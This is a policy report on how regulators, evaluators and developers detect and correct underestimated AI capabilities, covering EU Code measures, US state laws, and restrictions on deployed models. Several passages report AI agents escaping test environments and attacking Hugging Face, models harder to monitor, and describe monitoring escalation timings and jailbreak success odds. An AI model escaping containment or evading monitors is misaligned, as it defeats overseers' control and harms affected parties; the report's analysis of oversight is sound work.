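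Each document was titled "Simple request for information", and it is unclear how binding that made them. According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a simple request about some AI systems that the Office supervises. Article 91, which covers the models themselves, contains no such exception. Euractiv reports that a company that ignores a first request gets a second one and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

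Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not at first name the recipients, but in October she said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

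In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The answers arrived on 24 November, if KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* is correct.

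In December unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. More than three months after its first letter, the Commission was still working from documents. However, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), in September it was building secure environments so that it could test models itself.

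Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that some lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents, because the models were in testing and the Act has exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during development. The dispute matters less when a developer underestimates the capabilities of a model already on sale, because the research exemptions would not cover that model.

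### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got hands-on access well before the European Commission did. When The Decoder described the Commission's unsuccessful meetings about Mythos, AISI was the only public body that had tested the model directly. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Neither body began with a legal right to demand access to a model. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

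The two institutes have published some of their results. In their joint test of OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, the model solved 45% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, while the best older model they compared it with solved 35%. The institutes warned that they had limited time and resources and could have found more with more of either.

Testing by an outside institute is most useful before release, because the developer can still add a safeguard before the public has the model. But it makes the institute dependent on the developer for access to the next model. The institute can tell the developer privately, and perhaps say publicly, that the estimate looks low, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

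### Evaluators under the Code and auditors in Illinois

Virkkunen told ECO that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The voluntary EU Code of Practice sets out the explicit terms. Its signatories promise to have independent evaluators test a model before release unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

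Measure 3.5 of the Code adds testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. That last version matters most for finding low estimates, because it should refuse less often. The exception for models similar to safe ones applies here too. But if the developer underestimated the older model, it can use that mistake to keep evaluators away from the new one.

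Under the Code, a signatory also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators cannot compel the developer to do anything, but they can give the AI Office, which has that power, a reason to use it.

From 2028, Illinois will have yearly audits of whether large developers followed the law and their own frameworks. If a developer commits in its framework to ten attempts at each task with full tools, but its records show one attempt with no tools, the auditor can catch the careless test without running the model. If the developer commits only to "appropriate" testing, the auditor has little to hold it to. An annual audit may also come months after a release, when the developer may have already replaced the model.

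### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the case for this arrangement. Evaluators had usually received the finished model shortly before release, too late to catch something like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. They also learned little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covered every use of the model.

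Anthropic announced the first arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A team from METR began receiving employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged.

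The main advantage of checking a capability estimate from inside a company is that evaluators can compare the published score with everything the developer measured. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo means claims about models that secretly work against their developers, but the method suits a claim such as "this model cannot help a novice make a known pathogen" just as well. An evaluator could ask for the failed runs, repeat them with better tools and report whether the claim still holds.

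Embedded evaluation is voluntary. An embedded evaluator can publish only what its contract allows, and it can't stop a release. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what evaluators see, which risks they study and what reaches the public.

### Employees who report

An employee may be the only person who can tell whether a developer underestimated a model's capabilities by mistake or knowingly. Test logs record what the testers did, but an employee who was there knows whether a manager asked the testers to stop once the score looked safe.

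The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel alongside a complaints tool, and all submissions are confidential, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Mätzler also mentions a reporting channel for downstream providers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model. These businesses use the model heavily and may be among the first to notice that it can do more than its developer claimed.

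California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Whistleblowers cannot compel anyone to act, and publishing confidential files is legally much riskier than taking them to an authority.

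A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees may hesitate to speak candidly with outside evaluators. In October the company dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who rely on candid conversations with staff will learn less.

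### Money, secrecy, time and independence

Thorough testing is expensive, and it is unclear who should pay. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked CNBC, referring to the evaluators. One reply is that outsiders do not have to repeat everything. Suppose a developer publishes 40 scores and an outside team can afford to rerun 10, chosen at random. If one of the 40 is badly wrong, the team has a 25% chance of finding it. If four are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is

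1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%.

A small team is much better at detecting a habit of weak testing than a single mistake. It can improve its odds by starting with the scores closest to a threshold, where an error is most likely to change the decision.

Developers object that outsiders could leak their secrets. Anthropic says that some of the information behind its safety decisions would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These concerns justify not publishing everything, but they are a poor reason to refuse access to a few people bound by confidentiality. The EU Regulation requires the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. The harder problem is that readers then have to trust conclusions without seeing the evidence. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing how they tested, what they couldn't check and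 what the developer asked them to remove.

Evaluators have little time before a release, and even those inside a company may struggle to keep up. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people, his figure for METR's team, cannot audit a leading AI company because they would spend most of their capacity reading its documents. He is right if the aim is to vouch for everything the company does, but checking one estimate is a smaller job and can continue after release. A retest three months later can still lead to a new safeguard, though by then people may have used the ability that the first test missed.

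The most serious of these problems is that evaluators depend on developers. Evaluators who need a developer's permission, and sometimes its money, have a reason to be lenient. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already had a commercial partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding its shares, and the company has discussed pilots in which non-profit evaluators would use their own funding.

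Separate funding would help, but a developer could still end an evaluator's access if it disliked the findings. In the EU, it could not lawfully do this if the Commission had demanded the access. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, asks the EU to build its own capacity to verify developers' claims, including their evaluation results, because the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare. The Commission is the only outside checker with a right to access the model, but until it completes its own evaluation, it will rely largely on the developer's account.

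## When a developer must assess a model again

An outside team that gets a much higher score than the developer did can publish the result and ask the developer to test again. Whether the developer must do so depends on the promises it has made, the laws that apply to it, and what has happened since the release. The EU Code of Practice has the fullest set of re-assessment triggers, which are events, changes, dates or findings that oblige a developer to assess a model again. California and New York have fewer triggers and let each developer define the most important one.

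### Changes, dates, incidents and new evidence

The most obvious reason to assess a model again is that it has changed. If the developer trains the model further, connects it to a web browser or lets it reason for longer, the old test results no longer apply to what customers are using. The developer decides when to make the change, so it can test the changed model before releasing it.

Setting a date for the next assessment ensures that the model is tested again even when nothing seems to have happened, which is useful because testers usually don't know what they missed. But many scheduled tests will find nothing, and if an error comes to light the day after one, the next may be months away.

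An incident, such as a break-in that someone carried out with the model's help, can show that the model has an ability its developer thought it lacked. This is strong evidence, but the developer gets it only after the damage is done, and only if someone traces the harm to the model.

New evidence about the old assessment includes an outsider's higher score, a flaw in the scoring or a better way of testing. Such evidence can emerge even if the model hasn't changed since release. Wildlife and air-pollution rules also use new evidence as a trigger for reassessment. Without such a trigger, an honest measurement error can last indefinitely, because it doesn't change the model and may never lead to an incident that anyone notices.

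### Lighter tests and full assessments under the Code

Under Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's Code, signatories must keep assessing a model throughout its development and use. At "trigger points" they run lighter tests, which don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. Signatories choose these points and justify them in their safety frameworks. The points can be dates, stages of development, amounts of training computation, or changes in who can use the model or what it can connect to.

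In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the steps. The signatory must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires an update. Between full assessments, it uses the lighter tests, its monitoring and any incidents to decide whether to investigate further.

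Lighter tests are good at detecting changes in a model but poor at detecting errors in the original estimate. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks without giving it a debugger, and it solves 31. If the developer reruns the tests the same way every month, the model will keep solving about 31. The steady scores show only that the model hasn't changed, not how many tasks it could solve with a debugger.

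Even in a full assessment, signatories may reuse any part of an earlier one that is "still appropriate". This avoids needless work, but a developer that doesn't suspect its hacking test underestimated the model has no reason to redo it.

### Stating in advance when the justification would fail

In its Model Report, a signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.2 also requires it to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. The signatory therefore has to identify these conditions while it still believes its capability estimate is correct.

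If the developer in the hacking example uses the threshold of 60 and margin of 10 points from the first section's hypothetical case, it releases the model without the stronger safeguard. It could write that its justification for doing so fails if anyone, with any tools, gets the model to solve 50 tasks, because 50 plus the margin reaches the threshold.

The margin has to cover whatever testers haven't found yet, and they could still be missing something when the score is 52. That score is therefore not acceptable just because the margin was meant to absorb later gains, as the developer might argue. A better test may justify a smaller margin, but rarely no margin at all.

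A developer could instead write that the justification fails "if capabilities increase significantly". If a researcher later reported a score of 62, the two sides would first have to argue about what "significantly" means. The Code doesn't require numbers here, but it does require measurable risk tiers, so a developer should usually be able to give numbers.

OpenAI promises to document such conditions in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Code and California's SB 53. It also treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. This makes the conditions more important, because OpenAI accepts that a model may later prove more capable than the first test showed.

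Under the Code, the public gets at most a summary of the Model Report, so a researcher whose work meets one of the conditions may not know it. Publishing the score at which a developer's justification fails would not usually help attackers. Developers have a better case for keeping a condition secret if it names a tool that would make the model dangerous.

### Grounds for an update

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds. One is that a condition the signatory listed in advance has been met. Another is that the model's abilities or tendencies have changed, for instance through further training, extra tools or more computing power. A third is that the model's use has changed, perhaps because businesses have built it into new products.

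Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for reassessment, whether they involve the model itself or a similar one. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. A similar model can belong to another company, so one developer's incident can oblige a competitor to reassess its own model.

The most important example for low estimates is evidence against the assessment itself. It covers developments that cast doubt on whether the tests predict real behaviour, that materially improve testing methods, or that otherwise suggest the assessment is "materially inaccurate". A signatory therefore can't defend an old score just by showing that the model hasn't changed. If the Code had applied when Google's Project Zero reran Meta's hacking tests, the result would have been a clear ground for an update.

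Whether a developer must reassess a model is less clear when a testing method has improved but nobody has yet tried it on that model. A sensible middle course is to reassess if the new method would probably push the model's score past the point where its justification fails. A method that typically adds five points would then prompt reassessment of a model with three points to spare, but usually not one with 19. A literal reading would require an update after every material advance, so developers would constantly be rewriting reports that relied on older methods. Waiting until someone had used the new method on the model and found a problem would leave discovery to chance.

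### Deliberate changes and discovered errors

If a signatory deliberately changes a model and wants to put the changed version on the market, it must first finish the full assessment and update the report. If it discovers an error in a model already on the market, it should finish updating the report "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for the update. The Code sets no number of days for this. After confirming an update, the signatory has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. The signatory may take up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report straight away and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

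A developer can postpone an upgrade until it has tested it, but it can retest a model to correct an error only after finding the error. Still, it is odd that an untested upgrade has to wait while a model with a newly discovered ability can stay in use during the retest, even if the danger to the public is the same.

A short deadline for the whole assessment could produce another low estimate, because hurried testers are likely to miss abilities. The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks. A developer can decide much sooner whether the new evidence is credible and whether to restrict the model during the retest. The Code would be stronger with a fixed deadline for those two decisions.

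### The six-month update

Signatories must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each model that is among their most capable on the market. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances, meaning what its tools and setting enable it to do, have not changed since the last report.
- The signatory will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
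- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that the signatory already treats as safe.

The exception for unchanged models leaves a serious gap. If a developer missed half of a model's ability in January and hasn't changed the model since, it can truthfully say in July that the capabilities are unchanged. It would still have to act if it had reasonable grounds to doubt the January test, but a fixed date is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone having doubts. The Commission could close this gap by limiting the exception to developers that have repeated the main tests with current methods.

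Under the exception for similarly safe models, if the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped on the newer model. That is a long time when the newer model is already in use, because its capability estimate relied on a comparison that no longer holds.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code sets the deadline for a first incident report according to the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The period starts when the signatory learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The signatory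 must then report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving it.

In California, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act has the same 24-hour rule but sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours.

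The states require reports of far fewer incidents. Their definition covers thefts of weights and losses of control that injure someone, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades someone's control. If criminals hack a hospital by directing a model step by step, the developer probably doesn't have to report the attack to either state, even if it badly underestimated the model's hacking ability.

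Under the Code, a serious incident is itself a ground for a new assessment, but the state laws require the developer only to report it.

### Substantial modifications in California and New York

Both state laws require a transparency report for a new model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments in the report. Neither law specifies how much modification is substantial, but the developer must explain in its framework how it decides.

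A developer could choose a clear rule, such as treating an update as substantial if it raises the model's score on a dangerous-capability test by five points. The laws would then require the developer to follow that rule. If it instead promised only to use its judgement, the promise would be harder to breach, so the laws give a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague.

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, but this doesn't require retesting any models. If they materially modify a framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification" either. People can reasonably disagree about which changes are minor. Anthropic (2026) described both changes to the text of its voluntary policy in April as minor, although one clarified the definition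 of a capability threshold.

Neither state requires a developer to retest an unmodified model because of new evidence, even if an outsider shows that an estimate was far too low, unless the developer's own framework requires it. The ban on misleading statements adds some indirect pressure, because a developer that repeated the old estimate after seeing strong evidence against it would struggle to claim good faith. The laws don't settle whether leaving the original summary on a website counts as repeating the estimate.

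### What the companies promise

Anthropic used to have an unusually precise rule for when to reassess a model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last model given one, or once six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer uses three times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

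The six-month limit was meant to cover improvements made without retraining, such as a better hacking tool, which the fourfold limit could not measure. The rule was crude because models with the same effective compute can differ in dangerous skills, but anyone with the company's figures could tell whether it applied.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which cover its models' capabilities, how people might misuse them and the safeguards in place. Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, according to AINews. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that outside review is mandatory in special cases, such as when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has redacted the report significantly.

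The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops precise rules because, the company says, it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It relies on analysis and argument instead. This approach is more flexible, and a good Risk Report could identify a danger that a compute ratio would miss. But outsiders will find it harder to show that Anthropic should have retested a model and didn't.

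OpenAI's rules focus more on deployment. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new frontier models and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as a major new feature, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies as a result. In its newer governance framework, OpenAI says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which allows later testing but doesn't commit the company to it. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

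Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, set a goal of testing models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. In its 2025 versions, the company instead relied on alert thresholds, which are scores set far enough below a dangerous level to warn that a model could reach it before the next round of tests.

### One model from January to July 2027

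The dates in this example are invented. A large developer that has signed the Code releases the model from the hacking example, which scored 31 against a threshold of 60. In March, an unrelated software company publishes a tool that doubles the score to 62. The developer learns of this in April, when a researcher sends it the results.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | EU Code | California and New York |
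|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer releases the model | Full assessment finished; Model Report due the same day, or by 1 February if the AI Office accepts a delay | Transparency report due by release |
| 15 March | The software company publishes its tool | Developer should be monitoring for such developments, but has no fixed deadline for finding this one | No new duty |
| 12 April | The researcher sends the developer the score of 62 | If the result is credible, a new full assessment is due within a "reasonable" time | No duty to retest unless the developer's framework contains one |
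| About 10 May | Twenty business days have passed since the researcher wrote | A full retest of normal length could be complete; the AI Office gets access within five business days of a confirmed update | No new duty |
| 11 July | Six months have passed since release | Next scheduled update due, unless the developer has already updated the report or an exception applies | No new duty |

If the developer had built the tool and added it to its own product on 15 March, the Code would have required a full assessment before that date. In California and New York, the requirement would depend on whether the developer's framework treats a new tool as a substantial modification. Because the tool doesn't alter the model's weights, the developer might argue that there is no modified version.

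The companies' own rules would set different dates. If the developer followed Anthropic's current schedule, its next Risk Report would come three to six months after the last one, which might not be soon after the researcher's message. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, the six-month limit would have required a new assessment around 11 July, even if nobody had contacted the company.

Now suppose criminals use the tool to direct the model through a break-in at a hospital on 3 May, and the developer learns of the model's role the next day. If the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code requires a report by 9 May. Neither state is likely to require one.

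### When the developer does not know

In the example, people could use the model's full hacking ability for 56 days before a retest of normal length was complete. Half of that time passed before the developer heard about the tool. Duties that begin only when a developer learns of a problem also give it a reason not to look for problems.

The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to monitor models after release. Its suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, and watching software repositories and public forums. A developer that didn't look for such a tool might therefore breach its monitoring duty even though it didn't know the tool existed. In California and New York, a large developer must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but neither law requires it to look for evidence that its capability tests were wrong.

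New York's incident rule improves on California's by starting the 72-hour period when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion. A developer that has those facts can't gain time by delaying its decision, though it can still avoid learning them.

The AI Office could help by passing on what it learns, because signatories must take relevant information from the Office into account when they identify risks. But the Office would first need to notice the evidence. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to scan the frontier of AI development. Their statement, on the page of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, called for a special unit to do so.

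Developers also receive a lot of bad evidence, and requiring a full assessment each time someone posts a screenshot of an alarming answer would be unreasonable. They could ask researchers to state the model version, tasks, tools and number of attempts, and promise to accept or reject any report with those details within ten business days. In the example, the developer would have to decide by 26 April whether the score of 62 was credible.

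### Small gains that add up

The word "material" causes trouble when a model improves gradually. Suppose a developer updates its model every month, each update adds three points to the hacking score, and the developer treats gains of less than five points as immaterial. Starting from 31, the score reaches 52 after seven updates, past the point where the original justification fails. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, it never finds a gain large enough to require a full assessment.

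Developers can solve this by comparing each version with the last one they fully assessed. The gain would then be six points after the second update, enough to require a new assessment. The Code supports this approach, because signatories must ask whether anything has undermined the justification in the Model Report, and that justification refers to the version they assessed. The state laws don't specify which earlier version a developer should compare with.

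Anthropic's fourfold rule also measured growth in effective compute from the last comprehensive assessment, so small updates could add up to the limit. If each update had raised effective compute by 25%, the seventh would have crossed it, since 1.25^6 is about 3.8 and 1.25^7 is about 4.8.

Developers could define a "material" gain by how much room is left before the model's score reaches the level at which their justification fails. If that level is 50, a three-point gain matters more at a score of 48 than at 10, so a fixed number of points is a poor definition. A developer whose model scores 31 has 19 points of room and might promise a full assessment once the score reaches 41, when about half of that room is gone.

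The Code's exception for similarly safe models lets signatories ignore minor gains over the reference model if those gains don't materially increase the risk. If a developer kept replacing the reference with its latest model, each comparison could be reasonable on its own, but the gains could add up to a model much more capable than the original reference.

### Models used only inside the company

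A model can be dangerous before any customer has it. Employees may misuse it, someone may steal it, or it may escape a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before attacking Hugging Face. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies, notes that Anthropic made its Mythos Preview model available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

The Code's lighter tests apply during development, so they can detect new abilities in a model that nobody outside the company has used. But the Model Report isn't due until the developer puts the model on the market, so while only the company is using the model, the AI Office may not see the developer's reasons for considering it safe.

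In California and New York, using a model inside the company doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report. Large developers must instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state office must agree to the change.

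A quarterly summary can easily come too late. If a company uses a model internally for 42 days, and those days fall at random within a 91-day reporting cycle, the chance that no summary is due during that time is

(91 − 42)/91 ≈ 54%.

The summary also covers only assessments that the developer has carried out. The state laws require a framework to describe how the developer assesses risks from internal use, but they set no minimum frequency. A developer that wants to catch a low estimate early should promise in its framework to test a model before employees use it widely, and again whenever the model gets new tools or more autonomy.

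## Restricting, repairing or withdrawing a model already in use

When a new assessment shows that a model can do more than its developer thought, the developer still has to change the model or who can use it. It can add monitoring and filters, narrow access, take away the model's tools, suspend the model, withdraw it for good, or pause the training of its successors. Apart from the training pause, these measures work only if the developer runs the model on its own computers, where it can see and stop each request. None of them reverses what people have already done with the model.

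### Monitoring and filters

Monitoring is the mildest measure because most users never notice it. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

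Harmful activity could therefore continue for about an hour after detection, even if everyone keeps to the schedule. A response after an hour would have come early in the Hugging Face attack, much of which took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, but a ten-minute attack would already be over. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so a company that spends $10 million running them would spend about $2 million more on monitoring.

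Developers use classifiers to stop harmful answers before users see them. These smaller AI systems read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. A developer can quickly make an existing classifier stricter, but training one to recognise a new kind of misuse takes longer. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

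A filter can block far more legitimate requests than dangerous ones because attackers are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the filter blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. Out of a million requests, it will block 99 of the 100 from attackers and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

Attackers can also keep trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. The same calculation for Sol gives more than 99%. These figures cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, which have another chance to detect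 the attacker with each attempt.

### Narrower access and fewer tools

A developer can limit a dangerous ability to people it trusts instead of blocking it for everyone. OpenAI offered Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A developer can make such a change quickly if it already knows who its customers are, but otherwise it has to check them first.

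Restricting a model to trusted users hurts legitimate users outside that group, such as a hospital's security team that has to look for flaws with a weaker model. The developer also loses sales. OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so it has a commercial reason to widen access sooner than a cautious developer would. Restricting access also doesn't undo what earlier users learned, and it offers little protection if someone steals a trusted user's account.

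Removing tools reduces what a model can do without changing the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining projects one at a time. A developer can switch tools off quickly, but deciding which ones are safe to restore can take weeks. A coding assistant is much less useful while it can't run code.

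This measure is weakest when outsiders supply the tool. In the previous section's example, the developer couldn't remove the software company's hacking tool, so it would have to block requests made through that tool.

### Suspension, withdrawal and training pauses

A developer can suspend a model within hours if it runs the model on its own servers or those of its cloud partners. Every user loses access to the model, including those who had nothing to do with the danger, and products that depend on it may stop working. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sensibly advises businesses to build their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting. Suspension doesn't erase anything a user has saved, such as working attack code or laboratory instructions.

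Withdrawal has the same immediate effect but is meant to be permanent. It makes sense if the developer has no safeguard that would make the model acceptable, or if the model isn't worth repairing. The weights would still be dangerous if someone stole them, so the developer also has to delete them or store them securely.

Pausing training prevents a developer from building something more capable before it has corrected its mistake, and removes the risk of an accident during training, but it does nothing about a model that people are already using. Customers lose nothing immediately but wait longer for the next model. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Gioino (2026) reported in *We can't trust them completely* that OpenAI paused training again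 in late September after another escape from a test environment.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights as files that anyone can download and run on their own computers. If a developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can delete the original file and ask hosting sites to do the same, but this stops only new downloads from those sites. If 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and 99% of them delete their copies, 100 people still have the file, and any of them can upload it again.

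A developer can't repair copies of a model that users have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but someone who wants the dangerous ability will keep the old one. The filters around a hosted model aren't part of its weights, so users can run their copies without them. Users can also train away the refusals that the developer built in, or add tools that the developer never tested. The model's ability may therefore keep rising after the developer no longer controls it.

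A developer that intends to publish a model's weights should base its decision on what the model can do without any safeguards. It also needs a larger safety margin than for a hosted model, because it won't be able to add a safeguard if the estimate proves too low.

Published weights also make restrictions on other models less useful. An Economist editorial republished by Mint argues that a permanent block on advanced American models is unworkable because China's best models are only months behind and most have open weights. One of them, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, already matched the best American models of the previous generation. This is a good argument against permanent restrictions but a weaker one against temporary ones. In cybersecurity, a few months can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. A delay would probably help less with biological weapons, because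 protecting people takes longer than patching software.

### Acting on suspicion: Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had confirmed were necessary. After testing the model, the company could not rule out that it would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, Anthropic applied the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy for the first time. These included filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic said it might relax the protections if further testing showed that the model had not reached the threshold for ASL-3.

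Most users had little to lose, because the filters covered a narrow subject. Scientists working near that subject were more likely to notice them.

OpenAI faced a similar doubt about Astra in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached its Critical threshold, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

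Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, added protection for the weights, and monitored every use in which the model acted on its own. Eleven days later, a significant number of projects were still paused.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a public test of hacking ability, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

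If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, its staff would have spent most of August working on a Critical model under weaker controls. The case is less useful for judging restrictions on models already on sale, because Astra had no customers to disrupt. When OpenAI announced that it would release the model, it warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

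### A model withdrawn from OpenAI's own staff

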